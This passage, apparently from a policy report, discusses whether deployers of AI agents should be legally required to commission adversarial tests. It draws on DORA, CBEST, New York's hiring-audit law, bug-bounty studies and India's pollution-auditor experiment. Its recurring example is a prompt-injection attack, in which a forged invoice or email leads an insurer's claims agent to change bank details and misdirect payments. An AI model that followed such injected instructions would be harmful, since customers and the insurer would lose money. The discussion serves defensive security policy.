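| FTC Safeguards Rule | Financial businesses under the FTC, except small ones | Yearly, unless monitoring is continuous | Not restricted to outsiders | Mainly the firm |
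| PCI DSS | Many firms that handle card data | At least yearly and after significant changes | Qualified, independent staff or outsiders | The firm and its compliance assessor |
| FedRAMP Revision 5 | Cloud providers seeking or holding approval | Before approval, then yearly | Accredited outside assessor | The provider and federal agencies |
| CHECK | Nobody, by itself | Set by the customer | Companies the NCSC approves | Mainly the public body tested |

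Health care may face similar requirements. In January 2025 the US health department proposed adding penetration tests every year and vulnerability scans every six months to the security rules under HIPAA, the federal law on health information. The proposal would cover hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them.

In the table, the most demanding tests apply to few firms, while the broader rules allow much lighter testing. One reason is that a threat-led test takes a regulator's time as well as the firm's money. Suppose the EU extended these tests to 3,000 firms, each tested every three years. If 1,000 tests started each year and each lasted 60 weeks, about 1,150 would be under way at any time. If every test needed a manager and an alternate, and each official handled five tests, the authorities would need around 460 officials. These figures are invented,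 but they show why nobody could simply apply DORA's heaviest duty to every organisation that deploys an agent.

FedRAMP is a partial exception, since it requires every provider it covers under those rules to use an outside assessor every year. It can do this because the providers want permission to sell to the government. A regulator has no similar reward to offer a broker that has connected an agent to its own email.

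A rule for agents could borrow parts of several of these schemes. PCI DSS's requirement to test after significant changes would be useful, because a significant change to an agent matters more than the date. CBEST's rules against manipulation would also take little effort to apply to smaller tests. DORA's size thresholds would be a poor choice, because a firm's size indicates little about what its agents can do.

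### Whether the rules already cover AI agents

DORA probably requires the insurer to test its household claims agent, although the EU's AI Act does not. Paying claims is very likely a critical or important function for an insurer, and the agent is an application that supports it. If so, the insurer must have independent testers examine the agent at least once a year and must fix the problems they find. The duty depends on what the system does for the firm, so it is the same whether the insurer fine-tuned the model or bought the whole product.

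DORA's yearly testing requirement is the closest thing in force to a legal requirement for deployers to test their agents, and it applies to most of the EU's financial sector. Its weakness is that it requires only "appropriate" tests. An insurer could scan the server that runs its agent's harness, review the access controls and record the yearly test as complete. A supervisor might reasonably object that a test of an agent that reads mail from strangers is appropriate only if it includes hostile mail. But DORA's list of example tests does not mention prompt injection, so the insurer could argue in good faith that it had done enough.

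New York's rule has the same problem. An agent running on a company's computers is part of its information systems, so the yearly penetration test can include it, but the company decides what to test based on its own risk assessment. PCI DSS would be relevant only if the agent handled card data or could affect the systems that do.

Supervisors have begun to apply their existing rules to AI. New York's financial regulator issued guidance in October 2024 on using its cybersecurity regulation to manage AI risks, and stated that it added no new requirements. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, published non-binding guidance in December 2025 on managing the technology risks of AI under DORA. Both support the view that the general rules cover AI systems, but firms still have to work out what an adequate test attack on an agent would be.

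Threat-led tests are no more certain to reach the agent. The insurer would have to include claims handling in the scope, and one of the scenarios would have to involve the agent. Even then, testers try to reach the flag by whatever route works. If they could redirect a payment with one employee's stolen password, they might never email the agent, and the test would not show whether a forged invoice could have done the same. The authority could prevent this by asking for a flag that testers can reach only through the agent.

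Financial supervisors could close much of the gap without new legislation by stating that an appropriate yearly test of an agent includes attacks through every channel that outsiders can write to. This would not cover deployers in most other industries, which have no equivalent of DORA and no supervisor used to reading test results.

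## Whether mandated testing improves security

The UK's CBEST scheme has tested large financial firms with realistic attacks for more than a decade, and its regulators regularly publish summaries of the findings. Testers evidently keep finding serious faults, but it is much less clear whether firms are harder to attack after a compulsory test than before it.

### What CBEST testers keep finding

The Bank of England (2025) drew its latest summary from 13 assessments, in which it counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The 2023 and 2024 summaries give no number of assessments. None of the three gives the number of tactics that failed, so nobody outside the scheme can follow a success rate from year to year. The kinds of weakness are easier to compare, using the summaries that the Bank of England published for 2023 and the Bank of England published for 2024:

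| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and access | Critical servers without multi-factor login; poorly protected administrator accounts | Excessive access rights; weak passwords; shared administrator accounts | Excessive access rights; weak passwords; passwords stored in plain text |
| Configuration | Insecure certificates and templates | Unpatched, inconsistently configured systems | Unpatched, inconsistently configured systems |
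| Networks | Too few barriers inside corporate networks | Too few barriers; development systems open to live ones | Too few barriers; development systems open to live ones |
| Staff | Passwords in internal files; technical details in job adverts | Phishing; passwords in shared files | Phishing; passwords in spreadsheets; helpdesks that did not check who was calling |
| Detection | Too little logging; too few specialists | Poorly tuned alarms; failure to contain testers after noticing them | Poorly tuned alarms; failure to spot disguised traffic |

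All five areas recur every year. Several of these faults would matter to a firm that runs AI agents. In 2023, for example, the Bank found that firms gave excessive privileges to "non-human accounts", the kind of login an agent uses.

The Bank also listed successes in 2023. Some staff promptly reported simulated phishing, testers failed to crack some passwords, and some security teams removed the testers before they reached an important service. Firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even sophisticated attackers. This is evidence that good security works, but those firms may have had it before they were required to undergo testing.

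Firms' scores for gathering and using intelligence about attackers improved. This area was among their weakest in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 most firms rated it their strongest. However, the firms rated themselves, and those in the 2025 results may not be the same ones as in earlier years.

The recurring weaknesses have two plausible explanations. Firms may repair the particular faults that testers exploited and leave the causes in place. The Bank's 2025 summary gives this some support, warning that quick repairs often leave underlying weaknesses untouched. Alternatively, regulators may test different firms each year, so the same problems appear in each new group even though the firms tested earlier have improved.

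Data on individual firms would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose regulators test 13 firms in a year, six for the first time and seven for the second, and five of the six newcomers have too few barriers inside their networks. If six of the seven returning firms have the same fault, their earlier tests probably changed little, but if only two do, the tests probably helped. The published summary would list the fault as a common weakness either way. Comparing the returning firms with newcomers in the same year, as well as with their own earlier results, would account for improvements the whole industry was making anyway.

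The regulators probably have most of this data. They track each firm's repairs, and they urge firms to hire a different testing company from last time, which implies that some firms go through CBEST more than once. They could publish, without naming anyone, how many faults from the first test the second team found still open.

They could also publish how long the testers took to reach their goal and how soon the defenders noticed them. Those figures would be more informative than a list of successful attacks, which will probably never be empty. Testers imitate current attackers, who keep improving, so a firm could become much more secure and still receive a similar list.

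### Voluntary and compelled investment

Researchers have studied mandatory security investment more directly in American health care, where the law requires organisations to disclose breaches and where detailed records of such investment exist. These studies cover security investment in general, and none measures the effect of penetration tests, let alone tests on AI agents.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, used data on 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009 to compare security products, such as firewalls and encryption, that organisations adopted before a breach with those they adopted in response to one. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies an organisation's rate of security failures. Investment before a breach was associated with fewer failures, while investment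 afterwards made no clear difference.

However, early investment had a weaker effect when it came from outside pressure. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the paper, suggests this is because an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats it faces.

Opponents of a testing mandate could quote this result, but the full estimates are less helpful to them. In a check that measured investment by its estimated cost, early investment and legal pressure together multiply the failure rate by

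exp(−0.041*I* − 1.550*L* + 0.032*IL*),

where *I* is the amount of early investment and *L* is 1 if the factor that Kwon and Johnson call "Law" applies and 0 if it does not. Without the law, each unit of investment cuts the failure rate by about 4%. With it, each unit cuts the rate by only 0.9%. But the law itself goes with a failure rate 79% lower for an organisation that has invested nothing early, and the weaker return on investment does not cancel this advantage until investment reaches about 48 units. Kwon and Johnson therefore found that legal pressure made early investment less effective, which is different from finding that it made organisations less secure.

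Both estimates are uncertain. The weakening effect is about 1.9 times its standard error, which would just miss the usual two-sided 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 79% figure describes an organisation with no early investment, and organisations under legal pressure may differ from the rest in ways the model does not account for.

In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson (2013) argues from the same research that hospitals get better protection for less money by acting before a breach. Adversarial testing is a way of acting before a breach, so the finding modestly favours it, whether it is voluntary or required.

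In an earlier paper, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), Kwon and Johnson studied 243 hospitals, using a method that allows for compliance and breaches to affect each other. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations, but had no effect in those with mature ones. If testing works the same way, a mandate would do little for a large insurer with a good security team and much more for a broker that has never hired a tester.

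In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) give a reason to doubt that mandated testing improves security. They distinguish hospitals that build security into their daily work from "symbolic adopters", which adopt it mainly to look legitimate. They compare the latter to a house with an alarm sticker in the window but no alarm. They combined records of more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and counted how many security technologies each hospital had adopted, from one to ten. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time.

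Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. Among hospitals with more of it, the risk rose over time in one group and stayed roughly level after 2006 in the other. By 2013, the modelled yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the first group. That group must have been small, because overall there was only about one breach a year for every 50 hospitals. Angst and colleagues interpret the high-risk group as the symbolic adopters. Its members were more likely to be small, old and run for profit, and to belong to small hospital chains.

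Nobody observed whether these hospitals were adopting security for show. The model formed the groups from the pattern of breaches, so the higher risk in one group does not independently prove that its members were doing so. Hospitals with more monitoring technology may also detect and report more of their breaches.

Still, the worry about symbolic adoption applies easily to testing. A small broker could file a cheap scan each year without changing its agent's permissions. It would have the same compliance record as a careful firm but would be no less likely to be robbed than before the scan. A compulsory retest would make this kind of token compliance harder.

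### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has come closest to trying out a testing duty on organisations that deploy AI. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, summarises the rule, Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must hire the auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The duty falls on the employer, even though most employers rent these tools from a vendor.

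The audit required by Local Law 144 is a statistical calculation and involves no attacker. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages a group. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply.

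Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The low figure does not prove that the other 95% broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call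 the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty under it.

A law on AI agents could easily have the same loophole. If it covered agents that pay claims "without human approval", an insurer could have an employee click "approve" on every payment without reading it, and conclude that it no longer had to test.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves, because a rejected candidate could use a published audit in a lawsuit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients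 that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 published audits, in 44 reports, from the law's first 16 months. The audits had missing data on candidates' sex and race, and their results combined figures in unclear ways. Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives a reassuring ratio of 0.84. If the tool also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, it advanced only 42 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A test of the claims agent could be similarly misleading if the insurer left out cases that involve changes to bank details.

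Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central repository and a standard format. Both would suit reports on AI agents, though full details of unrepaired faults should go to a regulator rather than the public, because attackers could exploit them.

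Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff rang its helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

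The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including live demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The early results may therefore be a poor guide to what the law could achieve with better enforcement.

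Even a high publication rate would not show that the law had reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city to study how such tools affect employees.

CBEST avoids the worst of these problems because regulators choose the firms and see the results. A regulator could not do that for every deployer of an AI agent, but it could require every firm in a sector to declare whether it runs an agent with certain powers, such as making payments. An inspector could then check the answer of any firm that said no, and failing to declare would be a violation.

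### Measuring the effect of a mandate

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a testing mandate on breaches. One obstacle is that regulators choose firms for the most demanding tests based on their importance, which also attracts more attackers. Comparing these firms with untested ones could make testing look useless or even harmful. Supervisors also tend to pay closer attention to the firms they test, so any improvement might come from the supervision.

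Breaches are also too rare for small studies. Suppose that 2% of firms suffer one each year and that a compulsory test would cut this to 1.5%, a reduction of a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would need about

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

firms with the duty and as many without it, each followed for a year. At the 2025 rate of 13 CBEST assessments a year, the first group would take about 830 years to assemble.

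Broader rules offer better opportunities to measure the effect of testing. A researcher could compare breach rates at firms just above and just below the 5,000-consumer threshold in the FTC's Safeguards Rule, since these firms should otherwise be similar. But firms below the threshold are exempt from a few duties besides testing, such as having a written incident response plan, and the comparison could not separate the effects of those duties from the effect of testing.

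A supervisor could run an experiment on AI agents by choosing at random which insurers must commission a test this year, then having one team send forged invoices to copies of every insurer's agent six months later. The experiment would produce a result for every insurer, including those that no real thief had tried to rob. If the invoices fooled 40% of the agents without a required test and 20% of those with one, about 80 insurers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Resistance to one team's attacks is only a substitute for measuring money lost to thieves, but the experiment could produce an answer within a year.

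## Whether bug bounties can do the job instead

A firm that commissions a test pays for the testers' time even if they find nothing, whereas in a bug bounty it pays outsiders only for valid faults they report. If bounties found as much for less money, a law requiring deployers to commission tests would be hard to justify. Nearly all the evidence comes from conventional software. It suggests that bounties are good value for firms that can handle the reports, but work best alongside other kinds of testing.

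### Paying per fault

The main attraction of a bounty is that it gets many people to search for faults. If each of 30 researchers has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The firm usually pays only the first person to report a fault, so researchers who find nothing or report too late go unpaid.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for faults in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards for faults in Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. Both programmes were good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers. But bounties accounted for only 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of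 those in Firefox's, so both companies depended heavily on other ways of finding faults.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found significant differences between the vulnerabilities that outside researchers find, those that internal teams find and those that attackers exploit. This is a good reason to combine a bounty with internal testing. It also means outside researchers may overlook the vulnerabilities attackers would exploit, unless the rewards steer them towards those. A Swiss bounty on an electronic voting system offered up to €44,000 for an undetectable way to manipulate votes. An insurer could similarly pay its highest reward for a way to redirect a claim payment without setting off an alarm.

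That Swiss example comes from *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, in which Walshe and Simpson used data from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that run bounties for other organisations. Around the start of 2019, the average programme cost about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, or roughly $540 per report. Hiring another software engineer in London would have cost about $65,000 in the first year. Walshe and Simpson did not know how many faults the engineer would have found, so they could compare only the costs.

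The $84,000 figure leaves out platform fees and the staff time spent sorting reports, so a deployer should not treat it as a budget. Rewards for severe faults can also be high. Among the disclosed reports in the study, 8.5% were critical, and these earned an average of $7,924. If a firm received 156 reports with the study's mix of severities and paid the study's average reward for each level, it would pay about $236,000. Programmes that disclose their reports may pay more than others, which could explain part of the difference between the two totals.

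### How the supply of reports changes

Bounties attract the most attention when they are new. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public HackerOne programmes and found that weekly discoveries fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme that received 20 valid reports in its first week would receive about eight in its tenth and three in its hundredth.

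Researchers find the easy faults first, and each has a limited stock of ideas. As a researcher finds more faults in one bug bounty programme, the chance of finding another falls faster than the rewards rise. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the expected payoff from a tenth find is about 35% of the payoff from the first. Researchers therefore do better by moving to other programmes, and a firm gains more from recruiting new researchers than from keeping existing ones.

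Maillart and colleagues also found that each new programme launched in a month reduced the reports each existing programme received by about one. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found no statistically significant effect, using more than 3,800 monthly observations that included private programmes. They object that new firms may join because existing programmes are receiving many reports. But that would make new programmes appear to increase reports to existing ones, so it does not explain why the earlier study found a decrease. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in showing that new customers do not hurt existing ones.

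The two studies agree that older programmes receive fewer reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a programme older than three-quarters of the others received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one older than only a quarter of them, while the median programme received four. Walshe and Simpson saw a fairly constant rate after the initial surge, but they based this on only six programmes.

Higher rewards do little to reverse the decline. Sridhar and Ng estimate a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring only 7% to 15% more valid reports, or less than one extra a month for the median programme. Many researchers seem to care more about reputation and experience than money. The true elasticity is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate does not account for how severe the faults were. HackerOne's managers also thought the most skilled researchers were more sensitive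 to the size of the reward.

A firm's size made almost no difference to the number of reports it received, which is encouraging for small deployers. Financial firms received about two fewer reports a month than firms in most other industries, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this is statistically significant. Financial firms' systems may be more secure, or researchers may know that criminals would pay more for a way into a bank.

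Researchers may stay interested for longer in an agent that keeps gaining new tools than in software that rarely changes. Maillart and colleagues recommend publicising major updates to recreate some of the excitement of a launch. An insurer could do this whenever it gave its claims agent a new power, but it could not count on the same attention if the agent went a year without changing.

### Government bounties and disclosure policies

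Even an organisation with sensitive systems can run a bug bounty if it controls who takes part. The US Department of Defense began a pilot bounty called Hack the Pentagon in April 2016 and, according to Sridhar and Ng, required researchers to be based in the United States. Walshe and Simpson report that the researchers found 138 vulnerabilities and that the department later opened more of its systems to outsiders.

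A vulnerability disclosure policy is more limited than a bug bounty: it sets out how outsiders can report a fault without fear of a lawsuit, but need not offer them money. The US Department of Homeland Security has directed federal agencies to publish such policies. The directive requires agencies to provide a channel for reports but does not require testing, so an agency could comply for years without anyone examining its systems.

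Giving outside researchers a way to report vulnerabilities is still useful. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading researchers, which Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. HackerOne also found that 93% of the companies in the Forbes Global 2000 had no policy. HackerOne sells services for receiving such reports, so it benefits from these findings.

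A similar duty on deployers of AI agents would cost little. The insurer would need a web page, an address that someone monitors and a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A customer who noticed the claims agent following instructions in an invoice would know whom to tell. But customers seldom try to hijack their insurer's software, so this reporting channel would not replace adversarial testing.

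### What changes when the target is an agent

Most of the known AI bounties belong to large technology companies. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's programme focuses on security flaws in ChatGPT and the company's APIs, while Anthropic's covers model safety and is open only to invited researchers. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the Chrome bounty now covers problems in the browser's AI features. None of these programmes would pay a researcher for finding that a particular insurer had given its agent too much power.

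Google has a separate AI bounty that pays up to $20,000, according to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme excludes "content-related issues", which the summary says include prompt injections and jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safety rules). This may make sense for a developer that receives thousands of reports of strange chatbot replies. But a deployer that copied the exclusion could refuse to pay for a report of the bank-details attack, so its rules should reward reports of harmful outcomes, such as a payment to the wrong account, whatever technique caused them.

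Faults in agents can also be hard to reproduce. Suppose a hostile invoice works once in 50 attempts and the insurer's staff try it ten times. They have only an 18% chance of seeing it work, so they would usually reject a valid report. They would need about 150 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. The insurer can avoid much of this work by keeping good logs, because staff can then check whether the agent changed the bank details when the researcher says it did.

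Demanding stronger proof can also cause problems. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Reviewers wanted proof of exploitation that would have required a real attack, and they closed the reports without a reward. A researcher who has tricked the claims agent should not have to steal a customer's payment to prove it. The insurer could provide a copy of the agent with invented customers and accounts, which would also protect real claims from researchers who go too far.

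It may also be unclear who should fix the fault. The model developer, the harness vendor and the insurer could each act on the forged notice, so each could reasonably tell the researcher to report it to one of the others. *FLARE-AI* cites research that found wide variation in the quality, scope and accessibility of AI vendors' disclosure policies, so reporting the fault to a vendor might not work either. The simplest solution is for the insurer to pay a bounty for any fault that harms its own system and pass the details on.

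Many agents are inaccessible to outside researchers. An outsider can email a claims agent but cannot lawfully use a coding agent inside the company's network, or an internal tool like the one Binance's attackers exploited. The firm could give accounts to a few invited researchers. However, Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) argues that a bounty that admits only selected researchers, and pays some of them even when they find nothing, differs little from hiring a consultancy. Trail of Bits is itself a security consultancy, but the comparison is fair for internal agents.

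### The flood of AI-generated reports

Paying only for valid faults limits what a firm spends on rewards, but not the time its staff spend rejecting invalid reports. AI tools have made it cheap to produce reports that look like genuine discoveries. Suppose an automated report costs $1 to produce, one in 500 is valid and a valid report earns $2,000. Someone who sends 500 reports spends $500 to earn $2,000. If the firm's staff take 20 minutes to reject each of the 499 invalid ones, they lose about 166 hours.

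This happened to curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), and the project closed its bounty at the start of February 2026. In March, curl began accepting reports through HackerOne again, without rewards. The project leader's account, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), says that submissions then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities.

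Ending payments may have discouraged people from sending junk, but AI tools also improved over the same months, so the two effects are hard to separate. Either way, the problem became keeping up with real faults. By May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg, quoted by Willison, said he was working more than ever before. A release planned for October was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

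Other programmes struggled too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, paused its payouts, so Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript, stopped paying researchers. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. On 1 October 2026 Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software until 2027, but kept its other bounties open. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

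Google's experience looks very different from curl's, but reports involving AI seem to be improving on average. Liu, Lyu and colleagues used language models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Of the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share they confirmed rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Maintainers still rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5.1% of other demonstrations. Most of the reports in the study weren't claims for a reward, so the results may not apply to bounties.

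Bounty programmes have responded with stricter rules. Oyama and colleagues list many of them, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes those for Firefox:

| Programme or platform | Rule |
|---|---|
| Immunefi | New researchers may send one report a day until they earn a reward |
| Cantina | Researchers pay a deposit, which they lose if the report is spam |
| GitHub | Each report must include a working demonstration |
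| Firefox | Each claim needs a reproducible test case, and Mozilla's own tools get seven days to find a fault first |
| Node.js | New researchers without a track record may not submit reports |

If each report required a $5 deposit, the sender in the example would lose $2,495 on the invalid ones and no longer make a profit. Cantina returns deposits for honest mistakes, so a careful researcher risks little.

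Stricter rules can also drive away good researchers, but they don't affect criminals, who never use the platform. Oyama and colleagues model this as a race between the two groups to find severe faults. In their main example, the rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. For a firm that can process reports at no cost, total costs rise by 9% because attackers win the race more often. If reports are expensive enough to process, the rules save the firm more than they cost it. The processing cost at which the rules become worthwhile is higher for firms that would lose more from a breach. These results come from a theoretical model, but they suggest that an insurer with a lot to lose should spend more on reviewing reports before it makes them harder to submit.

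### Which deployers a bounty suits

A bug bounty best suits a deployer whose agent already deals with the public and whose staff can check reports and repair faults quickly. A large insurer, for example, could first commission a test of its claims agent, to avoid paying outsiders for faults an overnight scan would find. It could then offer a bounty to invited researchers working on a copy of the system, and open it to the public later if its staff could handle the reports. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

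A small broker would probably do better without its own bounty. The bounty might attract as many researchers as a larger firm's, but the broker may have nobody who can tell a real fault from a convincing fake. If the broker bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor could run one bounty on the standard product for all its customers. The broker would still have to check the permissions it gives the agent.

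A commissioned test is a better choice than a bug bounty for an internal coding agent, because the firm can give the testers access and tell them what to attack. It is also the better choice before any agent's launch, because a public bounty on a live system may reveal a fault only after customers have been exposed to it.

A law could still let some deployers use a bounty to meet part of a continuing duty to test, if they could show that people had searched for flaws. This is easier to show for agents than for most software, because the harness can log every hostile message. For example, an insurer could report that 40 researchers had made 12,000 attempts through email and attachments, but none through the new payment tool. The regulator could then ask for a commissioned test of that tool.

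## Whether testers paid by the tested firm can be independent

A deployer that commissions a test usually chooses the tester, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A tester that wants the next contract therefore has a reason to please the deployer. The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the results.

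### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to commission an annual audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water, and sends a report to both the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 factories, they randomly chose 233 for a system with four changes and left 240 under the ordinary one. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors'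 measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

To see how honest the ordinary system was, the researchers also had the colleges check some of the factories in it. The colleges found that about 56% of readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported roughly 85%, so about two-thirds of the violations went unreported. Auditors also tended to report numbers just inside the limit. For particulates (soot and dust), 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

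Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. Factories under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and shrank the gap between the auditors' figures and the colleges' from 29 percentage points to about five. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems and found that they were more honest when someone other than the audited firm chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

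Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts. These factories had reason to worry about an honest report because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the study, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about one factory in ten. A regulator that does not read test reports could not expect the same response.

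The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the auditor's work, since the factory can still pay for a favourable report. Back-checks do little if factories still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency still brings in business. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

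### Credit ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and many have a similar conflict of interest because the borrowers pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

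Companies that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when the team had visited that supplier before. Inexperienced, less trained and all-male teams also reported fewer.

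Neither study assigned the payer at random, so other differences could explain part of the results. For example, a supplier that offers to pay for its own audit may be confident of passing. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence of causation, but these studies suggest that the problem is not limited to Gujarat.

### What carries over to security tests

A polluting factory can measure its own emissions, so it learns little from an audit and may prefer that the regulator learn little too. By contrast, the insurer in the earlier examples doesn't know whether a forged invoice would fool its claims agent and stands to lose money if one does, so it has its own reason to want an honest answer. Security testers may even exaggerate dangers, as lawyers complained to Schwarcz and colleagues.

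A legal duty complicates this. If the report goes to a regulator, or might end up in court, the insurer may want to hear about every fault but have few of them appear in the official document. Some of the same lawyers had already tried to prevent unflattering reports. A small broker that wants only a certificate has incentives even closer to those of a factory in Gujarat.

A firm that commissions a security test can also get a mild report without asking anyone to lie. Gujarat's auditors had to measure the same list of pollutants and report them in a fixed format, so an auditor who wanted to hide a violation had to invent a number. By contrast, an insurer could leave the payment tool out of the scope, allow only two days, or give the testers a copy of the agent that cannot change bank details, and every sentence of the report could still be true. A rule on independence therefore has to cover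 who sets the scope as well as who writes the report.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

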